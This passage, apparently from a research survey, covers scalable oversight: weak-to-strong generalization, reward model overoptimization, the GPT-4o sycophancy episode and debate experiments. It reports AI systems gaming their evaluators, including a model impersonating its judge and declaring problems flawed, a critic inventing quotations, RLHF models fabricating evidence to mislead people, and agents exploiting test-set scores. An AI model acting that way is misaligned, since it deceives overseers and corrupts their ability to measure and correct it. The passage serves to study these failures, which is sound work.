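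To go further, the student needs knowledge of its own. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) describe a model in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and gets the hard ones, which the supervisor can't capture, from its own broader pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly builds pretrained knowledge into the student's starting point.

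Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of copies of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different stages of pretraining. Only the later copies surpassed their weak supervisors, and the change was abrupt enough that the researchers called it a phase transition. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its internal activations.

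Their theory suggests why the starting point matters. In a space with very many dimensions, a randomly initialized student points in a direction almost unrelated to the truth, and in their model even correct labels can't rescue it. Pretraining can place the student close enough for the labels to guide it. At a distance $r$ from the truth, training then pulls the student toward the truth with a strength of at least $\mu r$, while the supervisor's bias pushes it off course with a strength of at most $\phi$. The pull is sure to win only while

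$$r > \frac{\phi}{\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $\phi = 0.2$, the student is guaranteed to improve until it is within 0.1 of the truth. After that, the supervisor's bias may stop further improvement, and more labels with the same bias won't help. The student can become much more accurate than its supervisor and still keep a little of the supervisor's systematic error.

### Elicitation without any labels

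If the student already knows the answers, and the labels mainly add mistakes, one might do better without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this with a method called *internal coherence maximization*. The model labels the training examples itself, and a search looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

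The first term is high when the pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others, as it could if they all followed one concept it understands. The second term penalizes simple contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A, and keeps the search from giving every example the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change if the score goes up. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

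The table gives the accuracy of models fine-tuned on different labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem right? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

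On the blog posts, five people who attempted the task were right about 60% of the time. They judged only 100 test pairs, but the model's 20-point lead over them is too large to be chance. The model was using an ability that its potential supervisors lacked. Their labels for 48 training examples were only 54% accurate, and prompting the model with those labels did not bring out the ability.

The comparison on helpful responses is weaker evidence about whether a model can surpass people. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority verdict of four. The model therefore predicted a group's verdict better than individual raters' labels did, a gain that filtering out random error can produce. Labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model already trained on human feedback, gave 65.2%, about the same as the human labels.

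Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one with a reward model built from the model's own labels and one with a reward model built from Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A reward model for Claude Opus 4 then scored both assistants. They scored equally well on average, but the assistant without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. These scores measure predicted approval, which may differ from the quality of the answers.

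The method works only for concepts that are salient in the pretrained model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the model did no better than chance, because its representation of poetic quality had no connection to the sun. For the same reason, the method can't elicit an approver's unusual preferences from a model that has never learned them. People would still have to choose the concept and check that the model's version of the concept matched what they meant.

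### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute these results to pretraining in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. The method uses no labels for the task, but the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, which provides the supervision. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model, so coherent answers are ones the model could describe in few bits.

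Their example is a person's choice of sauces. A model gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of the four pairs that combine mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, even though mustard is a more likely burger sauce than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. Choosing all the answers together can therefore correct mistakes that come from choosing each one separately. It can also produce a consistent set of false answers, if the pretrained model gives that set a higher probability than the true one.

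Qiu and colleagues prove a limit on how far accuracy can fall from labeled cases to new ones, and the limit is tighter when the answers are more coherent. Among methods that favor short descriptions, the one that uses the best available approximation to the real data (in practice, a pretrained model) maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They warn that this doesn't make it the best method in practice. For the case with no labels, they offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument, but no proof.

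In a small experiment, a model with one billion parameters answered 100 grade-school math problems and repeatedly revised each answer in light of the others. Over 100 runs, its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. If each run had stopped at its best round, the average would have been 46%, but choosing that round requires knowing the correct answers, as it did for the student models of Burns and colleagues. In early trials without a correction that tied the model to its original behavior, some runs collapsed into answers that were highly coherent but wrong.

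Another of their tests suggests that coherence could help a weak judge. The researchers asked a very small model to assess GPT-5's solutions to hard math problems, and it gave higher probability to solutions GPT-5 had written to be convincing but wrong than to honest ones. When they instead measured how much each solution helped the small model predict the others in a group of related solutions, the honest ones scored higher. The experiment was preliminary and used only one kind of problem.

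### Automated researchers

In 2026, Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to a team of nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, the kind of task on which the students in 2023 had done worst.

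Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, meaning the student was almost as accurate as if it had learned from correct labels.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines that with the student's own view. Suppose the student, before any fine-tuning, gives response A a 30% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

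$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = 0.39,$$

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the result is 0.79 and the label stands.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The pretrained model's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a student that starts at 50% would accept the supervisor's choice. The researchers suspect they drew out those preferences badly, because they asked for a one-letter answer without letting the model reason first. They did not report a production trial of the method that reached 0.97.

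The agents also had help that a real overseer would lack. They never saw the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from those labels. The final methods learned from weak labels, but the agents used these test-set scores to decide which methods to keep. Some agents exploited the scores. They tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest one. They also changed one answer at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label.

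A method found this way could still be useful if it works elsewhere without such scores. The agents' best method transferred to checking math solutions and computer code after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. A second method transferred to math but failed on code, where the student's judgments were much weaker. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that the student had the knowledge to be recovered, but weaker evidence that an overseer without correct answers would find the way to recover it.

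### People as the weak supervisors

In nearly all of these experiments, the weak supervisor was a small model. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting human supervision to be harder. One was that today's models have already read human-level answers to most of the tasks. But the students in the photograph experiment recovered about half of the gap without having seen a classification label during pretraining, so a model doesn't need to have read the answers. The model that surpassed people on the blog posts, however, had probably read many posts by authors whose gender was clear from the text.

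The other reason was that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. The test that put the supervisor's opinion into each question shows that a student may gain little when copying is easy. Models can tell common misconceptions from the truth, as their 90.9% accuracy on that task shows, but no one was rewarding them for repeating the misconceptions, as an approver who believed them would. Burns and colleagues suggest testing how much this matters by having third graders supervise the strongest available models.

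## Does the gain last when a system is optimized for approval?

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments learned from a fixed set of labels. RLHF instead rewards a system's own new outputs, so a mistake that rarely affects the ratings can come to dominate the system's behavior.

### Predicting approval and maximizing it

Suppose that of every 1,000 answers a model writes, 899 are ordinary and worth 0.5, and 100 are good and worth 0.8. The last one is worthless, but so slick that the approval predictor rates it 0.9. The predictor rates the other 999 correctly, so it is 99.9% accurate.

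The simplest way to optimize for approval is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes $n$ answers, and the user gets the one with the highest predicted rating.

| Answers to choose from | Average rating of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

With up to about 40 candidates, choosing the highest-rated answer usually selects a good one. As the number grows beyond that, the candidates are increasingly likely to include a slick answer, which gets the highest rating and is chosen. The predictor is equally accurate in every row, but its one mistake, overrating slick answers, matters more when there are more candidates. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the answers were still improving.

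Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it makes a bad habit more common. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that rate no higher than $y$. If no two answers tie, best-of-n sampling changes the frequency of the habit by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\,U(y)^{n-1}\big).$$

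With $n=100$, the weight $U^{n-1}$ is 0.37 for an answer at the 99th percentile and practically zero for one at the median. How common the habit becomes therefore depends on how common it is among the very best-rated answers. Answers that show it can be rated lower on average and still dominate the selected answers, as long as a few of them are rated extremely highly. The same holds for RLHF, with the weight $e^{r/\tau}$ in place of $U^{n-1}$.

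### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Buying enough ratings from people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true or "gold" reward. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold reward.

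It rose at first and later fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both, $\alpha$ describes how fast the true reward initially rises and $\beta$ how fast the predictor's errors reduce the gain. Both values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so the distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, $n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.2, the true reward would peak at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 candidates, and return to its starting value at $d=5$.

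Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger predictors had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, but predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

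Random error can't easily explain the fall. If a predicted rating is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution, then each extra point of rating brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true value. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real, and the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on answers unlike those the predictor learned from. Longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, for example, so the predictor goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

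The problem remains when there is no separate predictor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods.

These curves show only the errors a predictor makes about its approver, not the approver's own errors, because the gold model was right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since real raters sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want.

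### A weak judge, alone and with a critic

The best recent test of what happens when the approver makes mistakes is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

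They tried three sources of reward:

1. **The judge alone.** The model, in the role of Alice, reasons in private and then writes a solution. The judge reads the solution and decides eight times, independently, whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favor.
2. **The judge and a critic.** The same model also plays Bob, who reads Alice's solution and criticizes it before the judge votes. Bob's reward is $1-r$, and training improves both roles together. This is a short form of the debate game.
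3. **True answers.** Alice earns 1 if her final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

When the judge attempted the validation problems itself, it solved 66.7%. Alice began slightly below that and soon overtook it.

| Source of reward | Alice's peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Held for many more steps |
| True answers | 77.3% | Leveled off |

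Even without a critic, Alice became about 6 points better at the problems than the judge that trained her. But the gain didn't last. As training continued, the judge's verdicts became less correlated with correctness, and Alice's reward rose while her accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal rather than by doing the task better.

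Alice began adding comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap:

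$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = 0.45.$$

This differs from the PGR in weak-to-strong experiments because its baseline is the peak accuracy Alice reached with the judge alone. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, Alice recovered 56% of the gap at peak accuracy with the judge alone, and 76% with the judge and a critic.

The stable accuracy matters more than the extra 2 points. A developer who has only the judge's verdicts sees the reward keep rising after accuracy peaks, so nothing in the training run shows when to stop. Finding the peak requires correct answers, and a developer who had those could train on them directly and reach 77.3%. A method for tasks without known correct answers therefore has to stay accurate as training continues.

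### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic could hack the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized Bob for going over. Even with the 150-word limit, he used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. The limits kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

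Instructions made little difference to what Bob learned. One prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward came only from votes against Alice. Training also overrode the researchers' instruction that Alice give wrong answers, and her accuracy climbed to about its usual peak.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to under 50 words. Alice hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped. Letting Alice reply to the critic helped more and nearly restored the accuracy she had reached with the normal judge and a critic. But in the debates, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations.

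Two other remedies led to faster hacking than the judge alone: having the judge pick the better of two solutions, and making Alice write in short numbered steps. A third, a critic that did not train alongside Alice, brought no improvement.

Hacking the judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. With only a fifth of the training problems, the run trained with true answers did much worse on new problems, while the run trained with the judge lost less of its reward. This is probably because a trick that fools the judge on one problem works on most others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

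The main result calls for caution, partly because it rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower and spent half of each batch on Bob, so slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking. Slower training wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, or why a reply from Alice helped further when the judge was weak. Mathematics also gives a judge something definite to check, whereas Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to recognize on subjective tasks.

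### Do people fall for it too?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a language model either to answer a question about a long passage and argue for its answer, or to write a program. For the passage task, they tried one predictor trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

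They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. The readers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialized predictor | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
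| Passages, general predictor | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often.

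Researchers disagree about whether this shows what ordinary RLHF does. In an ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The predictor was given no passage at all, so it had no way to check the answers. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, training could improve little except how convincing it sounded.

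Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general predictor, a newer model and the full passages. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not test the specialized predictor or repeat the human study, and the cuts affected only about a third of the problems in the programming task.

In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers defend the setup by saying that many developers have to cut long texts and that real raters often can't check a long source either. This describes some rating work fairly, but the original paper presented the result as a consequence of standard practice, and the new runs undermine that claim. The human study still shows that a model can become more convincing to careful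 people without becoming more accurate. Together, the two sets of runs suggest this is most likely when the source of approval lacks the information to tell right from wrong.

### The GPT-4o episode

Optimizing for approval can go wrong even when the approval comes from real users, as happened with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The update made the GPT-4o model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

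The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

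Before OpenAI launched the update, the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns. It completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

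Gao's curves show a predictor's ratings diverging from its approver's. Here many of the approvers themselves liked the outputs, so predicting their reactions more accurately would not have helped.

### What raters reward

Newer studies measure the preference behind such episodes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to different versions of one AI model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, that version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Yet participants found the more accurate version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy.

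In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality.

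In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), moderate validation improved ratings of the AI, but heavy flattery lowered them. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and two deliberately sycophantic versions, even though one of those versions was right only 8.7% of the time under pressure. Training on such ratings would probably favor a model that agrees a little too readily over one that flatters heavily, and slight over-agreement is harder to notice.

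None of these studies trained a model on the ratings they collected. Shapira and colleagues show how, in such training, a bias toward agreement in the comparisons becomes a bias in the predictor, which optimization then amplifies. In their computational experiments, such biases were common in reward models, and behavior drifted in every setup they tried. A model that very probably gives the same answer whatever the user believes hardly drifts, because it rarely produces the sycophantic answer that the predictor would reward.

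### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to stop optimizing before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues could do this because they measured the gold reward directly. A developer without true answers needs a measure that training has not optimized, such as experts' lengthy checks of a sample of outputs. The judgments of GPT-4o's expert testers were a measure of this kind, but OpenAI overruled them.

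Staying close to the starting model is safer if nobody knows where true reward peaks. The usual method is to penalize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which in Gao's experiments worked much like stopping early. The penalty gave no more true reward at a given $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ than training without it, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A strong penalty prevents real improvements as well as false ones.

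How far is it safe to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the distance to the number of comparisons $M$ behind the predictor. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, going further can't raise this limit and only adds risk. For best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons justify roughly ten times as many candidates. The reward for collecting them is small, however. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to 10,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 14%.

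In tests with a large reward model as the approver and up to 300,000 comparisons, the results closely matched the predicted dependence on $M$, even when a third of the labels were wrong at random. But Aouad and colleagues assume that the labels follow the true reward apart from random error. They don't say how far it is safe to optimize for the approval of someone who is consistently wrong.

Refreshing the predictor deals with unfamiliar answers directly. As the system changes, its answers look less and less like the ones the predictor learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard RLHF may then miss the best behavior even with unlimited training data. Developers can instead collect ratings of the system's latest answers, retrain the predictor and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance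 $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the true reward, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Going from one round to four would then add as much as going from four to sixteen.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds of RLHF with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and retraining the predictor on all the ratings collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes another partial remedy, which is to use several predictors at once so that one predictor's error raises an answer's score less.

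Both studies again used a reward model in place of the human and defined its judgments as correct. Neither remedy corrects for an approver's errors, and new thumbs-up data would have kept rewarding GPT-4o's flattery.

Correcting the approver requires information from another source, such as a critic. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. They were least likely to trust a wrong answer when they saw points both for and against it.

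A developer who knows the approver's bias can also correct for it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. To apply it, the developer has to identify the prompts in which the user is mistaken, and the penalty does not correct biases that nobody has noticed.

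## Do debate and decomposition help weaker judges in practice?

A critic can correct an approver's mistakes only if the approver is right more often after hearing the criticism. Researchers have usually tested this by asking a judge to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. They compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The results depend heavily on which advantages the debaters have over the judge.

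### Debates about a hidden text

The early successes came from experiments that hid information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had the full story and could support their arguments with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with a stronger AI model as the debater and both people and language models as judges.

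| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories score about 89% on questions like these, and Khan's human judges did almost as well after a debate.

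The second row shows no benefit from debate, probably because GPT-4 was unpersuasive when it argued for wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Michael's human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, much as a debater in the ledger example points the judge to a single payment.

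Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one a model found most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, as Irving and his coauthors had hoped. But this may depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

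The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the results are still clear evidence that debate can pass information from a system that has it to a judge who doesn't.

### When the judge can see everything

A judge may lack information or the ability to evaluate it. An approver who can't follow a proof usually has the second problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both gaps across nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and the same model or weaker ones judging.

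Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every set of questions. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge could not see the source text. Judges who could read the text did at least as well without a debate. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%.

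Kenton's team also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for. Judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate where one side chose and the other had to oppose it, judges did slightly worse than with the consultant when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong. During training, a judge who accepts a system's sincere mistakes will teach the system to keep making them.

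### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael's judges began with no strong opinions about the stories, but real approvers often have strong opinions about what they judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among skeptics, who were more often wrong at the start.

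*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compares human and AI judges in a larger set of experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges began with a correct general belief about their topic, and the rest began with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, debated in three turns of up to 100 words each.

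Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while under consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would score about 50%. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the final score is not clearly better than guessing. The judges started below 50% because many held false beliefs. Dropping those beliefs and guessing would have brought them to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The consultancy group started near 50% and could not have gained in this way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

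Two further results are more encouraging. Carro and colleagues added judges who had read a debate before a group discussion. Accuracy across the larger pool was 61.3%, but the 28% of judgments made with the most confidence were right 75% of the time. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterward. Group discussion of the debate did not improve accuracy further.

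The AI judges started with much higher accuracy, presumably because their training data covered many of the facts.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss by Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after both debate and consultancy.

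The researchers then instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

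Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, outnumbered judges gave in 26% of the time when they were right and 18% of the time when they were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, these rates were reversed. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help, which fits the earlier arithmetic about juries, where adding judges with the same misconception doesn't correct it.

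### A critic who can spot what the judge misses

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weak judge produce better training labels. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Every model was given the problem, and none had to defend an answer it had judged incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

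The researchers scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | How often the judge checked the solution itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
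| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% |

The last column covers a reviewed set of debates in which the judge reached the right verdict. The change for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions but remained significant.

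In the top three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer, but 31% when it also heard a critic. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. Five pairings are too few to fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from that of the models' general ability.

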